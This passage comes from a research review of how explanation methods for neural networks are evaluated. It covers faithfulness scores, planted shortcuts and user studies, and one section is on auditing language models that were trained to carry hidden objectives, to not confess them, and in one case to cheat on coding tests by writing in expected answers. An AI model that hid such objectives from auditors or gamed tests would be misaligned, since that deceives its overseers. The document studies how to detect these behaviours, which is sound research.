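- Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(the text without the rationale). Higher is better, because the model needed those words.
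- Sufficiency = f(x) − f(the rationale alone). Lower is better, because those words were enough.

If the explanation is an attribution, researchers can take its highest-ranked words as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

Comprehensiveness corresponds to a point on a deletion curve and sufficiency to a point on an insertion curve, so the two scores can conflict in the same way. In the lending example, choosing A and B gives a comprehensiveness of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 0.4, while choosing A and C gives a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so A and B win on the first score and A and C on the second.

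### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also uses the sizes of the numbers. The computer makes many random changes I to the input x and compares the change in output that the attribution φ predicts with the one that actually occurs:

Infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The term φ·I is the sum of each feature's attribution multiplied by the amount that feature changed. Lower infidelity is better. A related score, faithfulness correlation, removes random groups of features and measures how strongly the sum of each group's attributions correlates with the fall in output.

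The result depends on which changes the researchers choose, as two attributions for the lending example show. The first assigns 0 to A and B and 0.4 to C, the amounts the output falls when each problem is removed alone. The second assigns the Shapley values, which are 0.25 each to A and B and 0.4 to C. If the computer removes only one problem at a time, the first attribution has an infidelity of 0 and the second 0.042. If it tries every combination of removals equally often, the first has an infidelity of 0.071 and the second 0.036, so the order reverses.

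An attribution with a perfect infidelity score can also do poorly on other faithfulness metrics. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features and an output of 20, in which removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An attribution that lists those four numbers has an infidelity of zero. But the model outputs only 1 when given just its top two features, and the attribution ranked last of three on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

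### The replacement value can decide the winner

A computer can't simply take a pixel out of an image or an income out of a loan application. It has to put something in its place, and the choice can change which features seem important. For the rejected applicant in the points-based loan example, who had an income of £30,000, debts of £10,000 and three years of credit history, three common choices change the points total as follows:

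| Change to one feature | Income | Debt | Credit history | Order by size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | −60 | +30 | −12 | Income, debt, history |
| Set it to the average | +20 | +12 | +24 | History, income, debt |
| Raise it by £1,000 or one year | +2 | −3 | +4 | History, debt, income |

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the first order, SHAP gives the second and the plain gradient gives the third. If researchers score all three attribution methods by setting features to zero, gradient times input does best because it measures the same thing as the score.

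Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a similar result for deletion. For a linear model, the best possible methods are Integrated Gradients, occlusion and gradient times input when deletion replaces features with zero, but gradient saliency and SmoothGrad when it adds random noise to them instead. Since the model is the same in both cases, the change in the best methods doesn't reflect which method describes it better.

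They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image network, using over 2,000 photographs and 11 ways of replacing the deleted parts of an image, including noise, single colours and shuffled patches. The methods' deletion rankings depended heavily on the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a replacement that suited it.

### Removing features creates unfamiliar inputs

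When parts of a photograph are greyed out, the network's output may fall because the network has lost evidence it was using, or because the altered image is unlike anything in its training set. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were highly unusual for the network, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion rankings changed less than deletion rankings when the removed pixels were replaced with something else. Picard and colleagues attribute this to the unusual starting image, which favours whichever method makes the image look normal soonest.

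Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked pixels in a random order and in the order given by Grad-CAM. The random order made the network's performance fall faster, so by this measure it was a more faithful explanation than Grad-CAM's. A likely reason is that masking pixels scattered across the whole image disrupts a network more than masking a single region.

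One remedy is to remove the pixels twice, once with the most important first and once with the least important first, and measure the area between the two curves. If the order is random, both curves fall at about the same rate and the area is close to zero. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared this with deletion alone on one image network. Its version of deletion measures the area above the curve, so higher is better. On deletion, a random order scored 0.599 and Grad-CAM only slightly higher, at 0.628. On the area between the curves, a random order scored 0.008 and Grad-CAM 0.424.

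Realistic replacements have a different problem, which is that they can restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An image generator asked to fill in the missing background will paint more snow, so the network's output needn't fall and a correct explanation can get a bad score. They instead generated a separate replacement image for each network, designed to contain nothing the network responds to. It removed more information than the standard replacements did for the same degree of strangeness.

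### Retraining the model: ROAR and ROAD

Hooker and colleagues dealt with unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on them. In their method, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), researchers do the following:

1. Compute attributions for all the training and test images.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in every image, for example the top 10%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
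4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, then repeat with larger shares of pixels.

The score is a₀ − aₜ, where a₀ is accuracy on the original images and aₜ is accuracy after removing t% of the pixels. A higher score is better. The new network saw the same kind of replaced pixels in training, so their unfamiliarity no longer explains the drop in accuracy. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that several attribution methods did about as badly as random rankings on this test.

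ROAR takes a lot of computation because it trains a new network for each share of pixels removed. It also measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network relied on. Suppose a lender's model uses only missed loan payments, but people who miss those usually miss card payments too. A model retrained without the loan payments could learn to use the card payments instead. Its accuracy would hardly fall, so the correct explanation of the original model would get a poor score.

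A later method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), keeps the original network. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise:

new pixel = Σ (weight × neighbouring pixel) + noise

Researchers then measure the network's accuracy on the filled-in images. This takes much less computation because the network isn't retrained, and the images stay closer to normal ones. Blending neighbouring pixels may still put back some of the evidence, as with the snow.

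### What else deletion and insertion can miss

Even with a suitable replacement, an explanation may score well without being specific. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two heatmaps of the same image. Both include the pixels the model needed, but one also highlights many it didn't use. They scored 0.981 and 0.986 on insertion and 0.118 each on deletion, so the scores hardly distinguish them. A developer trying to find out what the model relies on would be better off with the heatmap that leaves out the extra pixels.

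*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that neither score measures whether an explanation distinguishes one class from a similar one. A saliency map that highlights a husky's fur might get a good score without helping anyone understand why the network chose "husky" over "wolf".

Researchers can also optimise the scores directly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes an explanation method trained on deletion and insertion. A good result on those two scores would show that the training worked, but it would be weaker evidence of faithfulness than a good result on a score the method was not trained on.

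### Localisation scores measure agreement with people

Some papers evaluate heatmaps by comparing them with objects that people have outlined in the images. Two scores are common:

- Pointing game: the percentage of images in which the most important pixel, according to the heatmap, lies on the object or inside a box drawn around it.
- Intersection over union: keep only the brightest part of the heatmap, then divide the area it shares with the outlined object by the total area the two cover. If the bright part covers 60 pixels, the object covers 100 and they share 40, the score is 40 ÷ (60 + 100 − 40) = 0.33.

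The outlines record where the object is, but the network may be using something else. A faithful heatmap for the husky network would highlight the snow and so get a low score. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that these scores penalise even a faithful explanation when a classifier relies on an object's surroundings.

Wang and Wang demonstrated this with a simple linear model that recognises handwritten digits. Each pixel contributes its weight times its brightness, so the correct explanation is known. The model's explanations scored 100% on the pointing game. They then changed the weights so that the top-left pixel contributed most to every digit. This raised the totals for all ten digits equally, so the predictions and the accuracy of 79.51% stayed the same. The explanations were still exactly correct, but their pointing-game score fell to 0%.

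Conversely, a program that only traces the edges in a picture could do well on the pointing game without using the network at all. Localisation scores therefore measure a kind of plausibility. They can mislead someone looking for a bug, because the maps that show a network relying on the wrong part of the image score lowest.

### The randomisation checks of 2018

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues introduced a check based on the idea that an explanation of what a network has learned should change if the learning is destroyed. In one version they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, a few layers at a time, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other they trained a network on images with random labels, from which it couldn't learn anything real about the classes. Neither version requires anyone to remove features or outline objects.

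Some methods produced much the same heatmaps anyway. Picard and colleagues described these methods as depending only on the input image. Their heatmaps could look convincing because they followed the outlines of objects, which is one reason researchers stopped judging heatmaps by eye.

Researchers still use versions of the check. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports the average rank correlation, over 100 images, between the attributions for a trained network and those for a network with random weights. A high correlation is a bad sign, but a low one is only weak evidence that the attributions are faithful. If we swapped the most and least important pixels in a faithful heatmap, the heatmap would still change with the weights and so pass the check.

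### How far the scores agree

In 2020 Tomsett and colleagues tested whether popular faithfulness scores were consistent with one another. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they found weak correlations between the scores, and the explanation method that ranked first on one score often ranked last on another.

Li and colleagues followed this with a larger comparison, the M4 benchmark. They used nine image networks, five language models and six attribution methods. Besides deletion, the area between the curves and infidelity, they included two other scores. The consensus score measures how similar an explanation is to the average explanation across several models. The planted-patch score is for networks trained on images with artificial patches that determine the label, and it measures whether the explanation finds the patch. These were the results for one image network,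 ResNet-50:

| Score | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (higher is better here) | 0.628 | 0.709 | 0.701 |
| Area between the curves (higher is better) | 0.424 | 0.377 | 0.369 |
| Consensus (higher is better) | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.820 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 2.496 | 2.373 | 2.323 |
| Planted patch (higher is better) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Each of the three methods ranks first at least once. Grad-CAM ranks last on deletion but first on the area between the curves, even though that area is calculated partly from the deletion score.

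Across combinations of model and method, deletion had a correlation of only 0.29 with the area between the curves, and almost none with consensus or infidelity. The other three scores agreed better with one another, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.59 after reversing the sign of those involving infidelity, for which lower is better. These figures combine differences between methods with differences between models, so we can't tell from them exactly how often two scores would rank the methods for a single model in the same order.

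Later comparisons found that results depend on the experimental set-up as well as on the score used. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) tested eight attribution methods on six types of network and four datasets, and found that different settings could rank the methods differently. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) attributes conflicting findings in the literature to inconsistent choices of replacement value, dataset and masking threshold. Results from two papers may therefore not be comparable even when both use the same score.

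*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of agreement. It applied 13 explanation methods to models that read documents such as forms and receipts, across eight datasets. Sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, two deletion-type scores and another correlation-based score all ranked the methods similarly. Infidelity didn't correlate with any of the other faithfulness scores, because it gave nearly all the methods almost the same value. Neither did monotonicity, a yes-or-no test of whether the output changes steadily in one direction, because the result was nearly always no.

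The scores that agreed all work by replacing features and measuring how the output changes. Occlusion, which scored as the most faithful method overall, works the same way. Saifullah and colleagues also used the same replacement values for every score and for generating the explanations. The agreement may therefore partly reflect what the scores and occlusion have in common. Saifullah and colleagues chose the replacement values by testing how various options affected the models' performance, but any fault in the chosen values could still affect all five scores.

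Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, computed a different score by adding up the effects an explanation assigns to each feature and checking how well the total reproduced the model's predictions on new data. When they ranked four explanation methods for the same model and dataset, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.45 with faithfulness correlation. The two scores agreed moderately, though both are supposed to measure how well an explanation describes a model.

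Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose to test which scores would detect it. Infidelity failed when they shuffled an explanation's values. This test is more informative than comparing scores with each other, because the researchers know in advance which explanation is worse. Such checks are not yet routine. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) notes that most publications don't report how their score relates to others, and proposes a standard form that would include this relationship and any known failures.

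### What disagreement means for usefulness

If two scores rank a set of explanations in opposite orders, they can't both predict how useful those explanations are for the same task. Weaker disagreement also sets a limit. If two scores have a correlation of r with each other, and both have the same correlation with usefulness, that correlation can be at most:

√((1 + r)/2)

For two uncorrelated scores (r = 0), the limit is 0.71. For deletion and the area between the curves in M4, which have a correlation of 0.29, the limit is 0.80. One score in a pair could still predict usefulness almost perfectly, but the other would then have to do much worse.

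Within these limits, several scores could still be moderately good predictors, so disagreement between scores doesn't show that they are useless. But evidence that one score predicts usefulness doesn't necessarily apply to another, or even to the same score computed with a different replacement value.

The limit also applies only to a single task. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores disagree largely because they test different claims about the model, and that the purpose of the explanation should decide which claim matters. In the lending example, a score based on removing features better fits the applicant's needs, while one based on restoring them better fits the needs of someone who wants to know what produced the high risk. Experiments are needed to show whether people do better with the higher-scoring explanation in either case.

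## Tests with planted bugs and shortcuts

When two faithfulness scores disagree about an ordinary model, it is hard to tell which is right because nobody knows exactly what the model relies on. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model with a fault they chose and checking whether explanations reveal it. The fault is often a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task, such as snow in the background of wolf photos.

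### How to plant a fault

Suppose a lender's developers want to know which explanation method would expose a shortcut. They could add a meaningless branch code to old loan applications, giving code 17 only to people who repaid, and train a model on this data. They would then change the code to 17 on applications the model had rejected. If the model now approves most of them, it relies on the code, and a good explanation of those approvals should rank the code first.

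In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) set out a procedure for planting shortcuts in text. They inserted invented words into copies of film reviews and Wikipedia comments and let those words determine the label. In the simplest version, a single word was enough. In a harder version, the label depended on the order in which two words appeared.

To confirm that the models had learned the shortcut, the researchers tested them on texts in which only the planted words predicted the label. Models trained with the shortcut got at least 99.7% of these right, while models trained without it got 50%, the same as guessing. On ordinary texts the shortcut lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points at most, so a standard accuracy test would not have raised suspicion.

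Bastings and colleagues then scored each attribution method on precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of planted words that appear at the very top of the ranking. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a developer has to read, on average, to find all of them. If an attribution ranks one of two planted words first and the other twentieth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 20.

Planting a fault can also settle what to replace a removed feature with. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses image networks with a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes the network give a wrong answer chosen in advance. Because the researchers have each image with and without the pattern, they can replace the pixels that an attribution ranks highest with the corresponding pixels from the clean image, instead of guessing at a neutral value.

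### Which bugs attributions revealed

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 attribution methods on four bugs. They grouped the bugs by whether the contamination was in the training data, the model or the inputs the model receives in use.

| Contamination | Bug | What the attributions showed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A shortcut: every bird has sky behind it and every dog has a bamboo forest | The background was important |
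| Training data | 10% of the labels are wrong | Much the same as with correct labels |
| Model | Random numbers overwrite some of the weights | With several methods, much the same as before |
| Test inputs | A network receives pictures of clothing after training on something else | Heatmaps that often looked like those from the right network |

The attributions did best on the background shortcut. The network correctly classified 97% of pictures that contained only sky or bamboo, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. To measure whether the heatmaps showed this, Adebayo and colleagues compared each one with two versions of the correct heatmap, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The first version put all the importance on the background. The second adjusted the first using the method's own heatmap for the background alone.

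Every method scored at least 0.78 against the second version. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the first, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. Those two variants had the highest scores against the second version. Even when researchers know what a network relies on, they still have to decide what a correct heatmap would look like, and that decision can move a method from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

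For the mislabelled examples, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of the same image from two networks, one trained with the image correctly labelled and one with it mislabelled. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all the methods. One likely reason is that a heatmap shows which part of a picture matters, and a network that has learned to call a particular dog a bird may still be relying on the pixels that show the dog.

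The test with overwritten weights applied the 2018 randomisation check to more methods. One was Guided Backprop, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. It and several related methods gave nearly the same heatmaps after all the trained weights in the later layers had been overwritten.

In the clothing test, gradient heatmaps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits had a visual similarity of 0.7, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was only 0.001. A developer comparing the two heatmaps by eye might therefore miss a change that a computer could easily detect.

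### People relied on the labels

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a heatmap from gradient saliency, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

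Participants firmly rejected the models with mislabelled training data, giving them median ratings of 1 or 2. They also rejected those with overwritten weights or unfamiliar breeds. But this was mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could see without a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on the labels in a task they know nothing about.

The shortcut is the more informative case, because a model with a shortcut can get the labels right. Here most participants said that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. These were the median ratings, with the similarity scores from the birds-and-dogs network for comparison:

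| Method | Sound model | Model with shortcut | Similarity to an ideal background heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 4 | 2 | 0.62 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 0.70 |

The heatmaps from gradient saliency and SmoothGrad seem to have helped, although ratings of the faulty model varied widely and some people still recommended it. Integrated Gradients matched the planted shortcut best of the three, yet its users gave the sound and faulty models the same median rating. This comparison addresses the question directly, but it is weak evidence against the score because the study was small and the similarity scores come from a different network.

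### When the user doesn't know about the shortcut

A developer who suspects that a model relies on the background of an image can check the heatmaps for this. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case of an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

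They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes made it predict the planted class more than 85% of the time. A network was sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal. They tested three kinds of explanation:

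- Attributions: gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop.
- Concept activation: the user names a concept, such as "stripes", and a method called TCAV measures how much the network's prediction depends on it.
- Training-point ranking: a method based on influence functions lists the training images that most affected a prediction.

Three measures capture different ways an explanation can succeed or fail. The known-signal measure scores how closely the faulty network's explanation matches the right answer on images that contain the signal. The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty and sound networks' explanations on images without the signal. If they are alike, the user gets no warning. The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' explanations on images with the signal, which should differ between the networks. A variant compares the sound network's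 explanation with one that highlights only the signal.

For attributions, all three use structural similarity. These are some of the results for the tag:

| Comparison | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands: faulty network's heatmap and the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands: sound network's heatmap and the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
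| Dogs: faulty network's heatmap and the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs: sound network's heatmap and the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hands without the tag: faulty and sound networks' heatmaps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The attributions highlighted the tag when it was present, even if the network did not use it. With gradient saliency on dog images, the sound network's heatmaps matched the tag slightly better than the faulty network's did. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected a sound network.

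Guided Backprop was best at highlighting the tag in faulty networks, so a test that included only those networks would have ranked it first. But it also raised the most false alarms. Its failure on overwritten weights in 2020 suggests that it may depend mainly on what is visible in the image, in which case it would tend to highlight a conspicuous tag whatever the network has learned.

None of the attribution methods reliably showed that a network relied on blur. This may be partly because a heatmap can show that the background matters without showing which property of it matters. TCAV raised fewer false alarms, and it detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them by name, but it did poorly on blur even then. When the user tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for faulty and sound networks looked alike. The training-point rankings were informative only if the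 user already knew the signal and chose a test image that contained it.

The cause-for-concern results don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that attributions give no warning of an unknown tag. By the paper's rule of thumb, the scores of 0.35 to 0.39 in the last row mean weak similarity, so most methods' heatmaps did differ between the two networks. But an engineer has only one network, and may not recognise its heatmaps as odd without a normal network to compare it with.

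Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned one group about possible shortcuts and gave the other no warning. Participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model. These are the medians:

| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Sound, warned | Shortcut, warned |
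|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. The explanations still helped somewhat without a warning, since people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, whereas people who saw only predictions rated both the same. But they still gave the faulty model a 3, the middle of the scale, and an undecided engineer may well deploy it.

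### A classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations do contain information about unknown shortcuts. They also criticised the similarity measures because, in a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. The measures also use different units for different kinds of explanation, so they can't show whether heatmaps are better than concept-based explanations.

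Their alternative puts a classifier in the user's place:

1. For each planted signal, train 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that don't.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each type, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which type it came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

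Cardozo and colleagues planted a signal in simple pictures of shapes, either a small square, a stripe, or noise across the whole image. The score for Integrated Gradients was between 0.72 and 0.83 on one dataset and at least 0.98 on the other. On the second dataset, it was almost as high for images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class it was planted in, although a person would see nothing unusual in their heatmaps.

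The classifier never gets a description of the shortcut, but it learns from thousands of explanations labelled with the right answer, all from networks with the same shortcut used in the test. An engineer with one suspicious network has no such labelled examples. A company could train such a detector by planting many likely faults in its own models, but the results don't show that it would recognise a new kind of fault.

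The two papers are therefore compatible, because a heatmap can contain enough information to identify a faulty network without helping the person who looks at it see the fault. A high Explainer Divergence Score shows that an explanation could be useful to someone with the right detector, but only an experiment with people can show that it is useful without one.

### Do faithfulness scores favour the methods that find the fault?

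Li and colleagues' M4 benchmark paper is one of the few that report both a standard faithfulness score and success at exposing a planted fault. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored clearly better than Grad-CAM on deletion, but both scored almost perfectly on the planted patch, so a better deletion score doesn't help when a fault is this easy to find.

Harder faults do separate the methods, but the order depends on the model. Bastings and colleagues compared an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, with BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018. This was the precision on short film reviews when the order of two planted words gave away the label:

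| Attribution method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from zeros | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from a placeholder word | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The best method for one model was the worst for the other. Earlier evaluations, some of which measured how predictions change when words are removed, had given conflicting recommendations. Pezeshkpour and colleagues considered the size of the gradient unsuitable because it can't be negative, so they averaged the gradient's components instead, as earlier work had done. With this method, they found single planted words only 12–13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this poor result to the averaging.

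A faithfulness score can also fall when a model improves. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes image networks trained to rely less on planted shortcuts. With one training method and a background strongly correlated with the label, accuracy rose and the networks relied more on the foreground. But the faithfulness score, which tests whether the highest-ranked features affect the output soonest and most strongly, fell for all six explanation methods. The score measures how well an explanation describes a network, not how good the network is, so a developer can't use a rising score as a sign that the bug has gone.

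The same gap appears when the explanation is a list of training examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) includes a removal test, which measures whether the listed examples matter to the prediction. The paper notes that this test doesn't establish whether those examples are the ones that drove the prediction, so it adds a second test with planted examples, where the right list is known.

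One weakness of planted faults is that they tend to be extreme. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier tests on text. In real data, a shortcut usually works only some of the time, and a model may combine it with legitimate evidence. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a shortcut at four different rates and checks whether explanations give less importance to real concepts as the model stops using them. One method, applied to photographs of faces, gave real concepts more importance as the model's accuracy on clean images fell (correlation −0.84). A test with a single faulty model could have missed this.

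### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers now plant faults in language models too. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. But such exercises need skilled auditors, who can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI agent in place of people. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

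The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating. In most conditions it also had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A large batch of texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
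| A large batch of chats in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| A large batch of replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model wrote the prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than chatting.

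The tools closest to explanations use a model's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders break this activity into features with short descriptions, and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about it. The five tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

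Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output contained strong evidence of the behaviour or allowed another model to name it. Tools that did well on these tests did not always help the agent, for three reasons:

- The agent neglected the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue a text, it never did.
- The output was distracting. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.
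- The agent didn't see what the evidence meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

This resembles the difference between Cardozo and colleagues' classifier and the people who looked at heatmaps. In both cases the information was there, but the investigator didn't use it. A person might use these tools better or worse than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but we couldn't tell which by testing only the tool's output.

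### Does success on planted behaviours carry over?

How researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles still identified the quirk far more often in some versions than in others, on average 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

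Researchers usually plant a behaviour by giving a finished model extra training on that behaviour alone. Szablewski and colleagues also mixed the behaviour into a normal stage of a model's training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. Those models were often among the hardest to interpret. The team recommends testing each tool on models made in several ways. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer technique that can bring out a planted behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it, but it has not yet been compared with other auditing methods.

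*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names were apparently the cause.

They collected many such cases and asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes internal activity in ordinary language. All three tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here. Changing the agent, the prompts or the settings made no difference.

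Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier because the extra training leaves obvious traces. An investigator can look in the model's internal activity for a concept unrelated to the conversation. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually in the conversation itself, so no concept looks out of place. The tools' output often included both the cause and the behaviour, but the tool that produces descriptions in ordinary language explicitly linked them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

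## Experiments that compare scores with what people can do

Few researchers have both calculated faithfulness scores for explanations and measured how well people perform with them. Most of those who have done both used heatmaps of images, and several tested simulatability by asking people to predict a model's outputs.

### Learning to predict a network

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and asked them to predict the outputs of image networks. Each session had two steps:

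1. Participants studied five images, each with the network's prediction. Most of them also saw a heatmap for each image.
2. They then predicted the network's output for seven new images, this time without heatmaps. They could still look back at the five images they had just studied.

Each participant studied 15 images over three sessions. Colin and colleagues removed the heatmaps for the second step because a heatmap can give away the answer. If a method coloured every husky red and every wolf blue, people could tell the network's prediction from the colour without learning anything about how the network works.

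Each participant belonged to one of eight groups. Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different attribution method, and a seventh saw no heatmaps. The eighth saw placebo explanations, which were heatmaps of the most eye-catching parts of each image, produced by a program that did not use the network.

Colin and colleagues measured usefulness as a ratio:

Utility-K = (accuracy after studying K images with explanations) ÷ (accuracy after studying K images without them)

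Accuracy is the share of participants' predictions that match the network's output, whether or not the network is right. In one task, people who had studied 15 images with Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted the network's output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had studied them without heatmaps. Utility-15 is the ratio of these two accuracies, 84.1 ÷ 62.9 = 1.34. A ratio of 1 would mean that the explanations made no difference. The ratios after five and ten images were 1.39 and 1.29. Overall Utility summarises the three ratios and is very close to their average, 1.34.

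Hase and Bansal used a similar test in 2020, with text and tabular data instead of images. They found clear benefits in only a few cases, such as LIME on tabular data. Colin and colleagues criticised their design because the same people made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment of 2016 had the same weakness. Comparing separate groups of people, one with explanations and one without, avoids this problem. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, still uses the before-and-after design to test language models' explanations of their own behaviour.

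### Heatmaps helped on two tasks out of three

Colin and colleagues chose three tasks that correspond to different reasons for wanting an explanation:

- Finding a bias: a network tells huskies from wolves by the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. In 2016 participants had said whether they trusted the classifier, whereas here they had to predict what it would do.
- Learning an expert's strategy: a network sorts leaves into two plant families that have similar shapes, so people have to notice finer details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
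- Understanding mistakes: a standard network, trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs, often confuses kit foxes with red foxes.

In the husky and fox tasks, half of the network's predictions were wrong, so someone who just named the animal would match the network only half the time.

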